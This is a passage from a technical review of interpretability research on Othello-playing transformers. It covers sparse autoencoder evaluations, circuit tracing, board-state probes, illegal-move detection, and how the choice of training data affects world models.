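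Nobody has a list of the features that a good SAE should find in a large language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures or by inspecting features one at a time (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*). Othello-GPT allows a more objective test, because a short program can compute the state of every square and linear probes show that the network represents it.

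### The sparsity trade-off

For a residual stream vector *x*, a standard SAE computes

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=W_d f(x)+b_d.$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary features, each a vector of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature *i*. The dictionary is usually much larger than the vector, for example 8,192 features for 512 numbers. Training minimises

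$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises differences between *x* and its reconstruction $\hat x$, and the second penalises feature activity. Without the second term, the SAE could reconstruct *x* almost perfectly using meaningless features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Researchers measure this trade-off with $L_0$, the average number of active features, and "loss recovered", which measures how well the network predicts moves when $\hat x$ replaces *x*.

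The penalty doesn't necessarily favour features for single squares. Suppose three neighbouring discs often belong to the opponent together, and the network stores "theirs" for them along three perpendicular unit vectors. Three separate features, each with an activation of 1, add 3λ to the loss. A single feature along the sum of the three vectors needs an activation of √3, so it reproduces the same network activation but adds only 1.73λ. Runs of one colour are common in Othello because a move turns over whole rows. An SAE can therefore meet its training objective and still learn features for rows of discs instead of single squares.

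### Nine features out of 180

In an early test in 2024, researchers trained their own copy of the network on 640,000 games, then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on its activations. Linear probes could find 180 board features in this copy, but the SAE recovered only nine of them.

To count as a match, a dictionary feature had to identify one state of one square with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

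$$\text{AUROC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12P(s^+=s^-).$$

If a feature's activations are 5 and 3 in two positions where a square is empty, and 4 and 0 in two where it is occupied, the empty position has the higher activation in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure doesn't require a threshold for calling the feature "on". The linear probes exceeded 0.9 for all 192 combinations of square and state except the 12 for the four centre squares, which left 180 to find.

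All nine matches were for whether a square was empty, which the network can compute without tracking flips. The best feature for disc ownership reached 0.86 and was for a corner, where discs can never change colour.

The choice between absolute and relative labels does not explain this result, because the researchers used the labels that suit linear probes (mine, theirs and empty), and "empty" means the same in both encodings. The quality of the copied network is a more serious concern, since its top move was illegal 5% of the time and the probes trained on it misclassified 10% of squares. But another group that trained SAEs on the original network reported very similar results.

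The number of good classifiers rose to 33 when the researchers moved to earlier layers and let the SAE use separate weights for encoding and decoding. Later experiments on the same copy compared ways of enforcing sparsity. Training with the usual penalty gave 29 good classifiers, and training without a penalty gave one. The best method gave 45 by leaving the 70 strongest activations unchanged and shrinking the others to small values.

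The criterion also excludes features that would be useful for reading the board. Suppose a feature is active exactly when D4 is "theirs" and D5 is "mine", which is true in a quarter of the positions where D4 is "theirs". D4 is always "theirs" when the feature is active, but the feature is inactive in the other three-quarters of those positions, so its AUROC is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The SAE did learn features for combinations, including one that was strongly active when five squares in a line all held white discs, and more weakly active when the same was true of the next line over.

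### Tracing a circuit through dictionary features

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also from early 2024, used dictionaries to follow a computation from one block to the next. The researchers trained a smaller network with six blocks, a 128-dimensional residual stream and no dropout. They trained a separate dictionary on the output of every attention layer and every MLP, rather than on the residual stream, so they could tell what each component had added.

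The dictionaries contained every type of feature that earlier probes had found, although the study did not count how many squares these features covered. Features in block 0 mostly represented the latest move, and some also represented the direction in which it flipped a disc. Board features appeared in blocks 1 to 4. In the last block, the attention layer had features for empty squares and the MLP had features for legal moves.

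Activation patching can produce combinations of activations that never occur in a real game. The alternative here is to calculate contributions directly. Attention outputs are sums once the attention weights are fixed, so they split exactly into contributions from earlier features. MLPs need an approximation. A neuron's output is its input *z* multiplied by a gate σ(*z*), which is near 0 when the neuron is off and near 1 when it is clearly on. If one holds the gates at their actual values, the MLP becomes linear, and an earlier feature $d_k$ with activation $c_k$ contributes

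$$\text{ADC}(c_kd_k)=w_e^{\top}W_{\text{out}}\big[(W_{\text{in}}\,c_kd_k)\odot\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)\big]$$

to the later feature whose encoder weights are $w_e$. Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the MLP's input and output weights, and ⊙ multiplies the entries neuron by neuron.

One of the traced circuits detects a flip. In moves 6, 7 and 8, White, Black and White placed discs on three neighbouring squares of a diagonal, and move 8 flipped the black disc in the middle. In block 0, three attention features represented these moves, and heads 6 and 7 supplied the information about who had made them. The MLP in block 1 combined the three features like an AND gate and activated a feature that assigned the middle disc to White.

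This circuit is closer to the real flanking rule than the neuron L1N421, which ignores who owns the discs below A4. But the circuit combines information about who placed the discs, which matches their current owners only if nobody has flipped them since. That was true here because the discs were new. The method also showed how a head in block 1 attends to the opponent's moves. The head's attention score came mainly from pairs of features and position embeddings that mark who made each move.

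The approximation misses features that work by switching a neuron off, because a gate held at zero passes nothing on. L1N421 depends on B4 in this way, through a double negative. For 180 MLP features, the researchers compared the five largest contributors found by their method with the five found by patching features directly. The two lists overlapped by 0.68 on average, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists.

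The dictionaries had defects. About 75% of their features were never active in 50,000 inputs, and the researchers suspect they set the sparsity penalty too low. In another circuit, which copied board information between moves, the three main contributors explained only a small part of the feature's activation, and many other features with nearly the same meaning supplied the rest.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

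Karvonen and colleagues replaced the count of matches with two scores and trained over 500 SAEs on each of two networks, the original Othello-GPT and a chess network. The Othello SAEs read the residual stream after block 5. Both scores start by treating a feature as on when its activation exceeds a fraction *t* of its maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x)=\mathbb 1\big[f_i(x)>t\,f_i^{\max}\big].$$

Coverage measures whether the dictionary has a single good feature for each fact about the board. For every fact *g* in a set *G*, such as "D4 is mine", it takes the highest F1 score of any feature, and then averages over the facts:

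$$\text{Cov}=\frac1{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_t\max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};g).$$

Board reconstruction uses the whole dictionary together. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues listed the facts that each feature indicates with a precision of at least 95%, meaning that the fact holds in at least 95% of the positions where the feature is on. On another 1,000 games, they predicted every fact indicated by any active feature, and compared the predicted board $\hat b_t(x)$ with the real board *b*:

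$$\text{Rec}=\frac1{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\max_t F_1\big(\hat b_t(x);b\big),$$

where *D* is the set of test positions. The best scores for Othello were:

| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The labels were "mine" and "theirs", and empty squares did not count. Every position came just before one of White's moves, so "mine" always meant white, and the labels "black" and "white" would have given the same scores.

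Features for combinations can explain why reconstruction is so much higher than coverage. The feature for "D4 theirs and D5 mine" has perfect precision for "D4 theirs" but is active in only a quarter of the cases, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. If three more such features cover the remaining cases, the four together identify "D4 theirs" perfectly, so its reconstruction score is 1 while its coverage score is still 0.4. In chess, where the best SAE scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on reconstruction, Karvonen and colleagues found many features for configurations of several pieces.

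The coverage gap may also be partly an artefact of the scoring. Cao and colleagues, who used the same evaluation suite, note that it divides by all 192 combinations of square and state, although only the 128 for "mine" and "theirs" can score. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 0.667. The linear probe's 0.99 exceeds that limit, so it must come from a different calculation. If the published 0.52 was calculated this way, the corrected figure is 0.78, and the real gap is less than half as large as the table suggests.

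The random network's score fits this explanation. The board holds about 34 discs on average, so each player owns slightly more than a quarter of the squares, and a feature that was always on would have an average F1 score of about 0.4. After the same correction, the random network's coverage rises from 0.27 to 0.40, which seems to be what one would get without any information about the board.

### Changing the penalty during training

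Karvonen and colleagues also introduced p-annealing, a training method that changes the sparsity penalty to

$$\lambda_s\sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s}$$

and lowers *p* from 1 to 0.2 as training proceeds. With *p* = 1, one feature with an activation of 4 costs as much as four features with activations of 1. With *p* = 0.2, the single feature costs 1.32 and the four cost 4, so the penalty comes closer to counting active features. It also reduces shrinkage, the tendency of the ordinary penalty to make even useful activations too small. Training starts at *p* = 1 because a low value from the outset tends to trap it in poor solutions, and λ changes along the way to keep the strength of the penalty roughly constant.

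SAEs trained this way had better coverage than standard ones and about the same coverage as gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is on and how strongly. Gated SAEs need 50% more computation per pass. The improvement is slightly surprising because a lower *p* also reduces the penalty for merging several squares into one feature, so merging is unlikely to be the only obstacle to finding features for individual squares.

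### Layers, corners and stable discs

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every block of their own copy of the network and mapped the squares that the best features identified, repeating this with ten random seeds. After block 0, the features concentrated on corners and edges. After blocks 1 and 3, the central squares also became prominent, and Du and colleagues link this to how often discs there are flipped. The accuracy of linear probes rose with depth, as in earlier studies.

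They conclude that SAEs reveal more distinct features than linear probes, whose maps looked more scattered. However, the SAE maps show how often each square appears among the 50 best features, while the probe maps show how many MLP neurons have weights similar to the probe's "mine" direction. A scattered map of neurons is weak evidence about whether the probe itself has found a distinct direction for each square.

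Du and colleagues also looked for features that represent stable discs, which cannot change colour for the rest of the game. Such features would be unexpected in a network that predicts random legal moves, because that task requires no strategy. They found the most matches after blocks 1 to 3. One feature predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.95 at the corner A8, 0.91 at B8, 0.89 at C8 and 0.88 at D8.

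A simpler explanation is that this feature indicates a disc in the corner. A corner disc is stable once placed, so "stable" at A8 means "occupied". Squares further along the edge become stable only through a chain that starts at a corner, which would explain why the scores fall with distance. The labels also overcount stable discs, because they treat an edge disc as stable if it is next to any stable disc, regardless of colour. With a black disc on A8 and a white one on B8, Black can still capture B8 by playing C8. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the results varied between two seeds and that "stability" may be a mixture of simpler edge and corner features.

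### Eight types of SAE at the same sparsity

Comparisons between types of SAE can mislead if one type has many more active features (a higher $L_0$) than another. With default settings, the eight types that Cao and colleagues compared had $L_0$ values from 32.5 to 1,808. They therefore chose a version of each with an $L_0$ close to 219, within a range of 184 to 260. All the selected SAEs had 8,192 features and took the residual stream after block 5 as input.

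Four of the types were standard and gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations for each input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number per input across a batch. The last two, SpaDE and a variant, activate a feature based on how close the input is to a stored prototype.

The eight SAEs' board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. By this measure, the highest-scoring SAE recovered almost the whole board and the lowest-scoring one recovered less than half of it, although they had similar numbers of active features. The type of SAE may not account for the whole difference, because the five SAEs from Karvonen and colleagues were trained on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled ones.

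An $L_0$ of 219 is also more than three times the number of squares, so these dictionaries had enough active features for one per square, with others left over for the latest move and the legal next moves. A shortage of active features therefore can't explain why they lack a clean feature for each square.

### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues then tested whether dictionary features help detect illegal moves. They took real games and replaced one move with a different legal move or with an illegal move from one of their three classes (an occupied square, an empty square that flanks nothing, or a square that only the other player could use). They left the other moves unchanged.

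Linear probes on the residual stream at the replaced move separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 89%. Probes that also predicted the class were right 78% of the time. They did worst on moves to occupied squares, even though occupancy is the simplest rule to check.

The second detector needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the residual stream moves from one position in the game to the next, and compares this step with the steps at the same move number in legal games:

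$$d_t=\lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert_2,\qquad g_t=-\frac{d_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the vector at move *t*, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation in legal games. A high $g_t$ means an unusually short step. The final score compares the four steps starting at move *t* with the four before it:

$$S_t=\sqrt{\tfrac m2}\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}g_{t+i}-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}g_{t-i}\right),\qquad m=4.$$

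On raw activations, the detector had an AUROC of about 0.68. It reached 0.76 for moves that flank nothing but only 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. Flips may explain the difference. A legal move flips at least one disc, so a move that flips none should change the board representation less and produce a shorter step. A move to an occupied square can still line up with discs as if it flanked them, and the network may represent flips as usual. Cao and colleagues did not test this, but one could with the probes for flipped discs.

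They also measured the steps using the dictionaries' feature activations instead of the residual stream. Several SAEs improved the detector, and the gated SAE was best, with an AUROC of about 0.75. This figure may be slightly too high because it is the best of eight results on the same 500 games.

The detector is too weak for practical use. With the best threshold on raw activations, it catches 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32% of legal ones. When the network played by itself, 11.5% of its games contained an illegal move, and about one move in 500 was illegal. At that rate, there would be roughly 240 false alarms for every illegal move caught. The score also depends on the next three moves, so the detector can't flag a move until those have been played.

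### Why supervised probes still do better

Supervised probes have an advantage over SAEs because they are trained on board-state labels. A probe can find a direction that accounts for very little of the activation, as long as it predicts the label. An SAE's training loss falls most when it reconstructs the largest parts of the activation, whether or not they relate to the board.

An SAE also works best when only a few of many possible features are present at once. In an Othello position, each of the 64 squares is always in one of three states, so the board features that the probes are trained to detect are dense. Because SAE training favours sparse descriptions, the SAE may describe the board in some other way.

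Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested whether poor reconstruction of the activations could be the cause. Working with a six-block network for a 6×6 board, Zhang trained SAEs to preserve the network's predictions instead of its activations. Legal-move accuracy, originally 99.62%, stayed at or above 99.3%. Zhang then fitted decision trees to predict the features from about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game. The trees achieved F1 scores above 0.99 for 35.8% of the features after block 0, but for only 10.2% after block 4, where a linear probe still read 98% of the squares correctly.

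A dictionary can therefore keep nearly everything the network needs for its predictions without having a simple feature for each square. Zhang attributes the remaining unexplained features to the network's representation and rules out a fault in training. That inference is too strong, because different dictionaries can preserve the same predictions, and another one might be easier to describe.

Zhang's edits suggest that information about one square is spread over several features. In one position, Zhang switched off ten features related to an opposing disc on one square. The probability of moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20.0% to 34.1%, while switching off an unrelated feature raised it only to 20.4%. The features influence the prediction, but all of Zhang's edits used a single game. On the full-sized board, adding a single probe direction for a square at every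 layer had changed the predicted moves almost without error in 1,000 cases.

The low coverage of SAEs is thus weak evidence against squares as the units of the network's representation. The features for combinations of squares are not strong evidence for larger units either, since the sparsity penalty would produce them even if the network stored every square separately. One could test whether the network represents a combination itself by comparing how the combined feature and the sum of the probe directions for its squares affect the predicted moves. If the effects are the same, the feature is probably a shorter description of separate squares. If the feature has an additional effect, the network may represent the combination itself, as it does in the neurons that detect board patterns.

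Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good by $L_0$ and loss recovered, although the larger ones were better at recovering the board. They could detect this difference only because the board state was known. The main problem for networks whose features nobody knows in advance is that such a gap would be hard to notice.

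## Training on random games, championship games and altered rules

Most of the evidence so far comes from the synthetic model. Li and colleagues also trained a network of the same design, the championship model, on games between human tournament players. It predicts legal moves less reliably than the synthetic model and has a less accurate internal board. The reason for this difference matters beyond Othello because people do not choose at random from everything the rules allow when they write or play.

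### Tournament games and random games

Li and colleagues took championship games from two online archives, of 7,605 and 132,921 games, and trained on 80% of the combined set. Their synthetic training set has 20 million games, about 180 times as many. They describe it as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree. Taken literally, this would make a move more likely the more ways there are to continue after it. But Nanda found that the synthetic model gives all legal moves nearly the same probability, which suggests a simpler procedure in which a program picked each move at random from the legal ones.

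The two sets also reward different predictions. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probability for each move *a* after the moves *s* matches how often the players choose it:

$$Q^*(a\mid s)=P_{\text{players}}(a\mid s).$$

In the running position, Black can play at B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3. Suppose tournament players only ever chose D3 or E3. The network with the lowest possible loss would then give zero probability to both the legal move B3 and the illegal move B4. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) describes the same problem in chess, where training on expert games does not teach a model to distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones.

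### The championship model

On held-out tournament games, the championship model's top guess was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the synthetic model on random games. That is about three illegal guesses per game. Li and colleagues also trained probes for black, white and empty on it. The table shows the percentage of squares the probes got wrong, and how much higher the nonlinear probe's error was than on the synthetic model:

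| After block | Linear | Nonlinear | Nonlinear, excess over synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.2 | 12.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 23.8 | 10.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 23.7 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 23.6 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 23.6 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 23.7 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 23.8 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| 7 | 24.3 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

The linear error of about 23.6% is weak evidence about the championship model in particular, since linear probes with these labels also fail on the synthetic model. The nonlinear error of 9.4%, or six squares per board, is more informative. The two models have almost the same nonlinear error after block 0. The synthetic model's error then keeps falling for six more blocks, while the championship model's error falls little after block 2 and rises after block 3. The championship model seems to have learned the rough estimate of the board that one block can compute, but few of the later corrections.

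Measured against Garg's baseline without flips, which is right on about 80% of squares, this board is rough. The championship model's 90.6% accuracy covers 53% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect board, compared with about 91% for the synthetic model. The comparison is approximate because Garg measured the baseline on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, reports that Nanda and colleagues also tried linear methods with relative labels on the championship model, with poor results.

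The two models' latent saliency maps also differ. In the synthetic model's maps, the discs that make a move legal score highly. They usually do in the championship model's maps too, but so do many discs that don't affect legality. Li and colleagues consider this natural because expert moves depend on features of the whole board.

But the extra discs are weak evidence of strategy. The edits go through a probe that misreads six squares per board, so an edit meant for one disc may disturb others. A fairer comparison would use a synthetic model with an equally inaccurate board, such as one whose training stopped early. If its maps were still clean, the scattered scores in the championship model would be more likely to reflect strategy.

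### Separating the possible causes

There are fewer tournament games than random ones, they cover a narrower range of positions, and their players are trying to win. Li and colleagues also tested each network on games of its own kind, so the two error rates are for different tasks. Separating the effects of these differences would require changing one factor at a time and testing all the networks on the same positions. Several experiments do part of this.

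Baldwin's favourite-corners network still had an internal board, although the players in its training games strongly preferred some moves to others. A network can therefore develop an internal board when moves are not equally likely, at least if players depart from their preference often enough to keep the positions varied.

### Seven language models and the number of games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven existing language models on both of Li and colleagues' datasets. The smaller models were GPT-2, BART and T5, and the larger ones were Flan-T5 (3 billion weights) and LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights each). They varied the number of training games from 2,000 to the full sets, which contained about 113,000 championship games and 23.8 million synthetic ones after they set aside 20,000 games from each.

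They scored the models in two ways: whether the next move was legal, and whether the moves were legal when the model had to produce two in a row. These are the error rates in percent, from the best to the worst of the seven models without language pretraining:

| Training games | One move | Two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Championship, 2,000 | 20.9–49.8 | 48.8–78.5 |
| Championship, 20,000 | 4.8–17.7 | 20.8–36.3 |
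| Championship, all | 3.6–5.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Synthetic, 2,000 | 35.6–73.6 | 71.2–88.2 |
| Synthetic, 20,000 | 23.7–37.8 | 63.1–77.1 |
| Synthetic, 200,000 | 13.6–21.2 | 43.6–48.6 |
| Synthetic, 2 million | 7.7–16.3 | 26.4–36.3 |
| Synthetic, all | below 0.1 | 2.8–5.5 |

When trained on 20,000 games, every one of these models made fewer illegal predictions with championship games than with synthetic ones. The full championship set also gave lower error rates than 2 million synthetic games. The synthetic model's near-perfect score therefore depends heavily on the size of its training set. The lower error rates do not show that tournament games teach the rules better, because human players repeat familiar openings and use a smaller part of the game tree. This makes it easier for a network to guess a legal move in another human game.

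The figures also depend on how Yuan and Søgaard trained the models. In the early SAE study, a copy of Othello-GPT trained on 640,000 random games had a one-move error rate of 5%, lower than any of these models had with 2 million. Some of the errors may come from stopping training too soon rather than from a lack of games.

The two-move results are harder to interpret. Yuan and Søgaard use them to test longer-term planning, but producing two legal moves in a row needs no plan. Once the first move is legal, the second is another one-move prediction. If the chance of error is *e* each time, the chance of at least one error is

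$$1-(1-e)^2\approx 2e,$$

which is below 0.2% for a one-move rate below 0.1%. The reported rates of 2.8% to 5.5% are many times higher. Either the models do much worse after their own moves than after moves from the test games, or the two tests differ in some other respect. The first explanation would be surprising for the synthetic games, where a model's own legal move is as typical as any other.

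### Language pretraining and similar features

Yuan and Søgaard also started from versions of the same seven models that had been pretrained on ordinary text. Excluding the full synthetic set, where every model scored below 0.1%, their one-move results give 49 comparisons between models with and without pretraining. The pretrained version did worse in 38, better in 10 and the same in one. They suggest that knowledge of language can interfere with learning the rules of the game.

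These results give little evidence that general language training helps a model learn Othello, but whether it hurts is less certain. The pretrained Flan-T5's error rate rose from 25.4% to 45.0% when the number of synthetic games grew from 20,000 to 200,000, which suggests unstable training. For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, Yuan and Søgaard trained only a small set of added weights and froze the rest. If they did the same for the versions without pretraining, most of the weights in those versions stayed random, and the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining.

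Their other experiment asks whether different models learn similar features. They ran two models on the same games, took the vectors from the last layer at each move, and looked for a linear map *W* that turns one model's vectors $F_1$ into the other's, $F_2$:

$$W^*=\arg\min_W \lVert WF_1-F_2\rVert.$$

In the supervised version, they fitted the map to matching positions from 1,000 games. In the unsupervised version, they used no matched positions and trained the map to make one model's vectors indistinguishable from the other's to a second network. They then refined the map and measured the cosine similarity of the aligned vectors. Across seven pairs of models, the similarity ranged from 0.69 to 0.96 for championship games and from 0.73 to 0.97 for synthetic games.

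This seems to be weaker evidence for an internal board than probes provide, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. The method never compares the vectors with a board, so two models could have similar vectors because both represent the latest move, the stage of the game or the likely next moves, which are especially prominent in the last layer. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on synthetic games their top guess was illegal about a quarter to a third of the time, yet the similarity was high. Repeating the measurement on untrained networks, or after removing information about the latest and next moves, would show how much of the similarity comes from the board.

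### Equal numbers of games in chess

Karvonen blamed the championship model's poor results on its small dataset and tested the idea in chess, where human games are plentiful. He trained two networks on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The smaller one has eight blocks and about 25 million weights, like Othello-GPT. Its moves were legal 99.6% of the time, and linear probes identified the contents of 99.1% of squares, compared with 75.0% on an untrained network. Removing a piece from the internal board raised the share of moves legal on a board without that piece from 41.0% to 90.4%.

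Training on games that people play to win can produce a board representation that researchers can read and edit with a linear probe. However, the comparison is between 140,000 Othello games and 16 million chess games, so both the game and the number of games differ. The chess board is also easier to track, partly because Karvonen's notation often names the type of piece that moved.

Balogh and Jelasity come closer to changing one thing at a time. They trained chess networks on 500,000 random games and on 500,000 high-quality games, and used larger sets of both kinds. An opponent then played White against each network, choosing only legal moves, and won the test if the network ever replied with an illegal one. Each of the 1,000 tests began with ten moves from a training game. The table shows how often two of these opponents succeeded:

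| Training games | Random opponent | Opponent using the network's top legal move |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 41.9% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3% | 51.3% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 17.2% |
| 16 million Lichess | 10.7% | 28.7% |

With training sets of equal size, neither random nor championship games have a consistent advantage, and larger sets helped with both. This supports Karvonen's view that a small dataset caused much of the championship model's trouble.

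The Lichess network was robust partly because the test positions were familiar. When Balogh and Jelasity began the tests with 20, 40 or 60 random moves instead of familiar openings, a random opponent drew an illegal move in 24%, 36% and 50% of games. Their strongest opponent, which looks for the move most likely to draw an illegal reply, succeeded in 67%, 79% and 86%, up from about 39% after familiar openings. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the same opponent succeeded in 97% of games even after familiar openings, so training on random games does not guarantee that a network learns the rules reliably either.

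They also tried to remove the effect of strategy directly. Using the same human games, they trained networks to assign equal probability to every legal move instead of predicting the move the player had chosen. This changes the target but keeps the same positions, a comparison that has not been made for Othello. However, many of these networks broke down as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data. The Lichess version eventually lost to a random opponent in 91.4% of games, but that figure reflects both the new target and the problem of game length.

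### Two routes to the same board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a model can predict single moves accurately despite having a poor world model, because different boards often share some or all of their legal moves. They treat Othello as a finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The current state alone determines the possible continuations. This property allows two tests that need no probes.

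The compression test uses pairs of move lists that lead to the same board, such as C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5. The same continuations are legal after both lists, so a network that tracks the board should allow the same ones after each. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. For each pair, they sampled 30 continuations to the end of the game from the network's predictions after one list, and the network failed if it did not allow all 30 after the other.

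A network could pass this test by ignoring its input and treating every move as legal. The distinction test therefore uses lists of moves that lead to different boards. After C5 and C4, Black can play B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3. After C5 and C6, Black can play C7, D6, E3 or F4. B3, C3, D3 and F3 are legal only on the first board, so any of them distinguishes it from the second immediately. E3 is legal on both, so a continuation that begins with E3 can only distinguish them at a later move.

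Let $B_W$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal on the first board but not on the second, and $D_m$ the continuations that the network allows after the first list but not after the second. Let $B_m$ and $D_W$ be the same sets with the network and the rules exchanged. The scores are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B_W\cap D_m|}{|B_W|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B_m\cap D_W|}{|B_m|}.$$

Recall is thus the share of real differences that the network respects, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. Vafa and colleagues sampled the continuations, since there are far too many to list, and ran each test 1,000 times:

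| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The fine-tuning results in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* might suggest that the synthetic model merges boards with the same legal next moves. If it does, its recall is hard to explain.

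Li and colleagues had already found that the championship model made 500 times as many illegal guesses as the model trained on random games, and had more than five times the probe error. Vafa and colleagues understate this evidence when they write that existing tests show the two networks performing similarly. But the championship model's compression score of zero, no better than an untrained network's, is a much starker result.

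The score may exaggerate the failure, for two reasons. First, the 1% threshold suits games of uniformly random moves. An ideal network for those games gives every legal move a probability of at least 1/60, or 1.7%, and every illegal move zero. A network for tournament games can reasonably give bad but legal moves probabilities close to 1%, where a tiny change decides whether they count as allowed. Second, the two sets of predictions must agree on all 1,500 checks, from 30 continuations of 50 moves each. If they had a 1 in 300 chance of disagreeing on each check, independently, the network would pass less than 1% of the time.

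Although legality depends only on the board, a perfect predictor of human play should sometimes make different predictions for the same board, because the order of the earlier moves may show how good the players are and what they intend. Karvonen found that his larger chess network represents player skill. A linear probe could tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Adding a "high skill" direction raised the network's win rate against a chess program from 16.7% to 43.2% on boards that began with 20 random moves. He suggests that the network took the random moves as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves to follow.

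### Replacing some of the moves

Vafa and colleagues' other experiment does not depend on a threshold. They let each network play whole games by choosing its top move, but replaced some of these moves with other legal ones. The replacement was either a random legal move or the legal move that the network ranked lowest. The table shows the share of games in which all the network's moves were legal:

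| Chance of replacing each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, random move | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Championship, lowest-ranked move | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic, random move | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic, lowest-ranked move | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The championship model has a perfect score without replacements, despite making three illegal guesses per tournament game, because a network playing its own top moves stays on the most familiar lines. It also always produces the same game from a given opening, so the first column covers very few distinct games.

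When each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 55% of games contain no replaced move. If all of those games were legal, the 66% in the table means that only about a quarter of the games with a replacement stayed legal to the end. Cao and colleagues take these results as a sign that the championship model probably memorised sequence statistics.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a less drastic result. When a network trained on real Othello games was given random legal ones, about 95% of its next moves were legal on average, falling to 88% after 15 moves. The two results are compatible, because a network with a 95% chance of making a legal move each time would get through 59 moves without an error only about 5% of the time. The network has learned a good deal that carries over to unfamiliar positions, but not enough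 to usually get through a whole game without an illegal move.

A narrow range of training positions is the most likely cause of this fragility, and *Agentic Large Language Models* explains the gap between the two Othello models in the same way. The number of games could also contribute, since the championship model was trained on fewer games as well as a narrower range of positions. Vafa and colleagues' experiment with taxi routes in Manhattan provides some evidence about which matters more. They trained two networks of the same size, one on 31 million near-shortest routes and one on 91 million random walks. Distinction recall was 0.24 for the first and 1.00 for the second. A smaller network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes scored 0.20, so a larger network and ten times as many purposeful routes improved recall far less than random routes did.

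For Othello, one could train a network on a random sample of 112,000 synthetic games and run the same replacement test. If it failed as badly as the championship model, the number of games would be enough to explain the failure. If it did much better, the range of positions or the way players choose moves would have to be part of the explanation.

### Networks that learn two sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues kept the number of games fixed and changed the rules. Their MetaOthello networks have Othello-GPT's architecture and train on 40 million random games, half from one game and half from another, without any label to tell them apart. Besides ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, there are three variants:

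- In NoMidFlip, a move turns over only the two outermost discs of a flanked row, so the game departs from Classic only when somebody flanks at least three discs in a line.
- In DelFlank, the starting discs are spread out, players may move next to any of their own discs, and flanked discs leave the board instead of changing colour.
- In Iago, the rules are those of Classic, but the tokens stand for different squares.

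The mixed networks' predictions scored at least 0.983 in every game, on the scale where 1 is perfect. Chawla and colleagues then trained separate linear probes for each game and compared the directions for "mine", "theirs" and "empty". The cosine similarity was about 0.95 between Classic and NoMidFlip, and about 0.67 between Classic and DelFlank. Rotating one set of directions to match the other raised the similarity between Classic and DelFlank above 0.90 in most layers, and it raised the similarity between Classic and Iago from 0.03 to 0.98.

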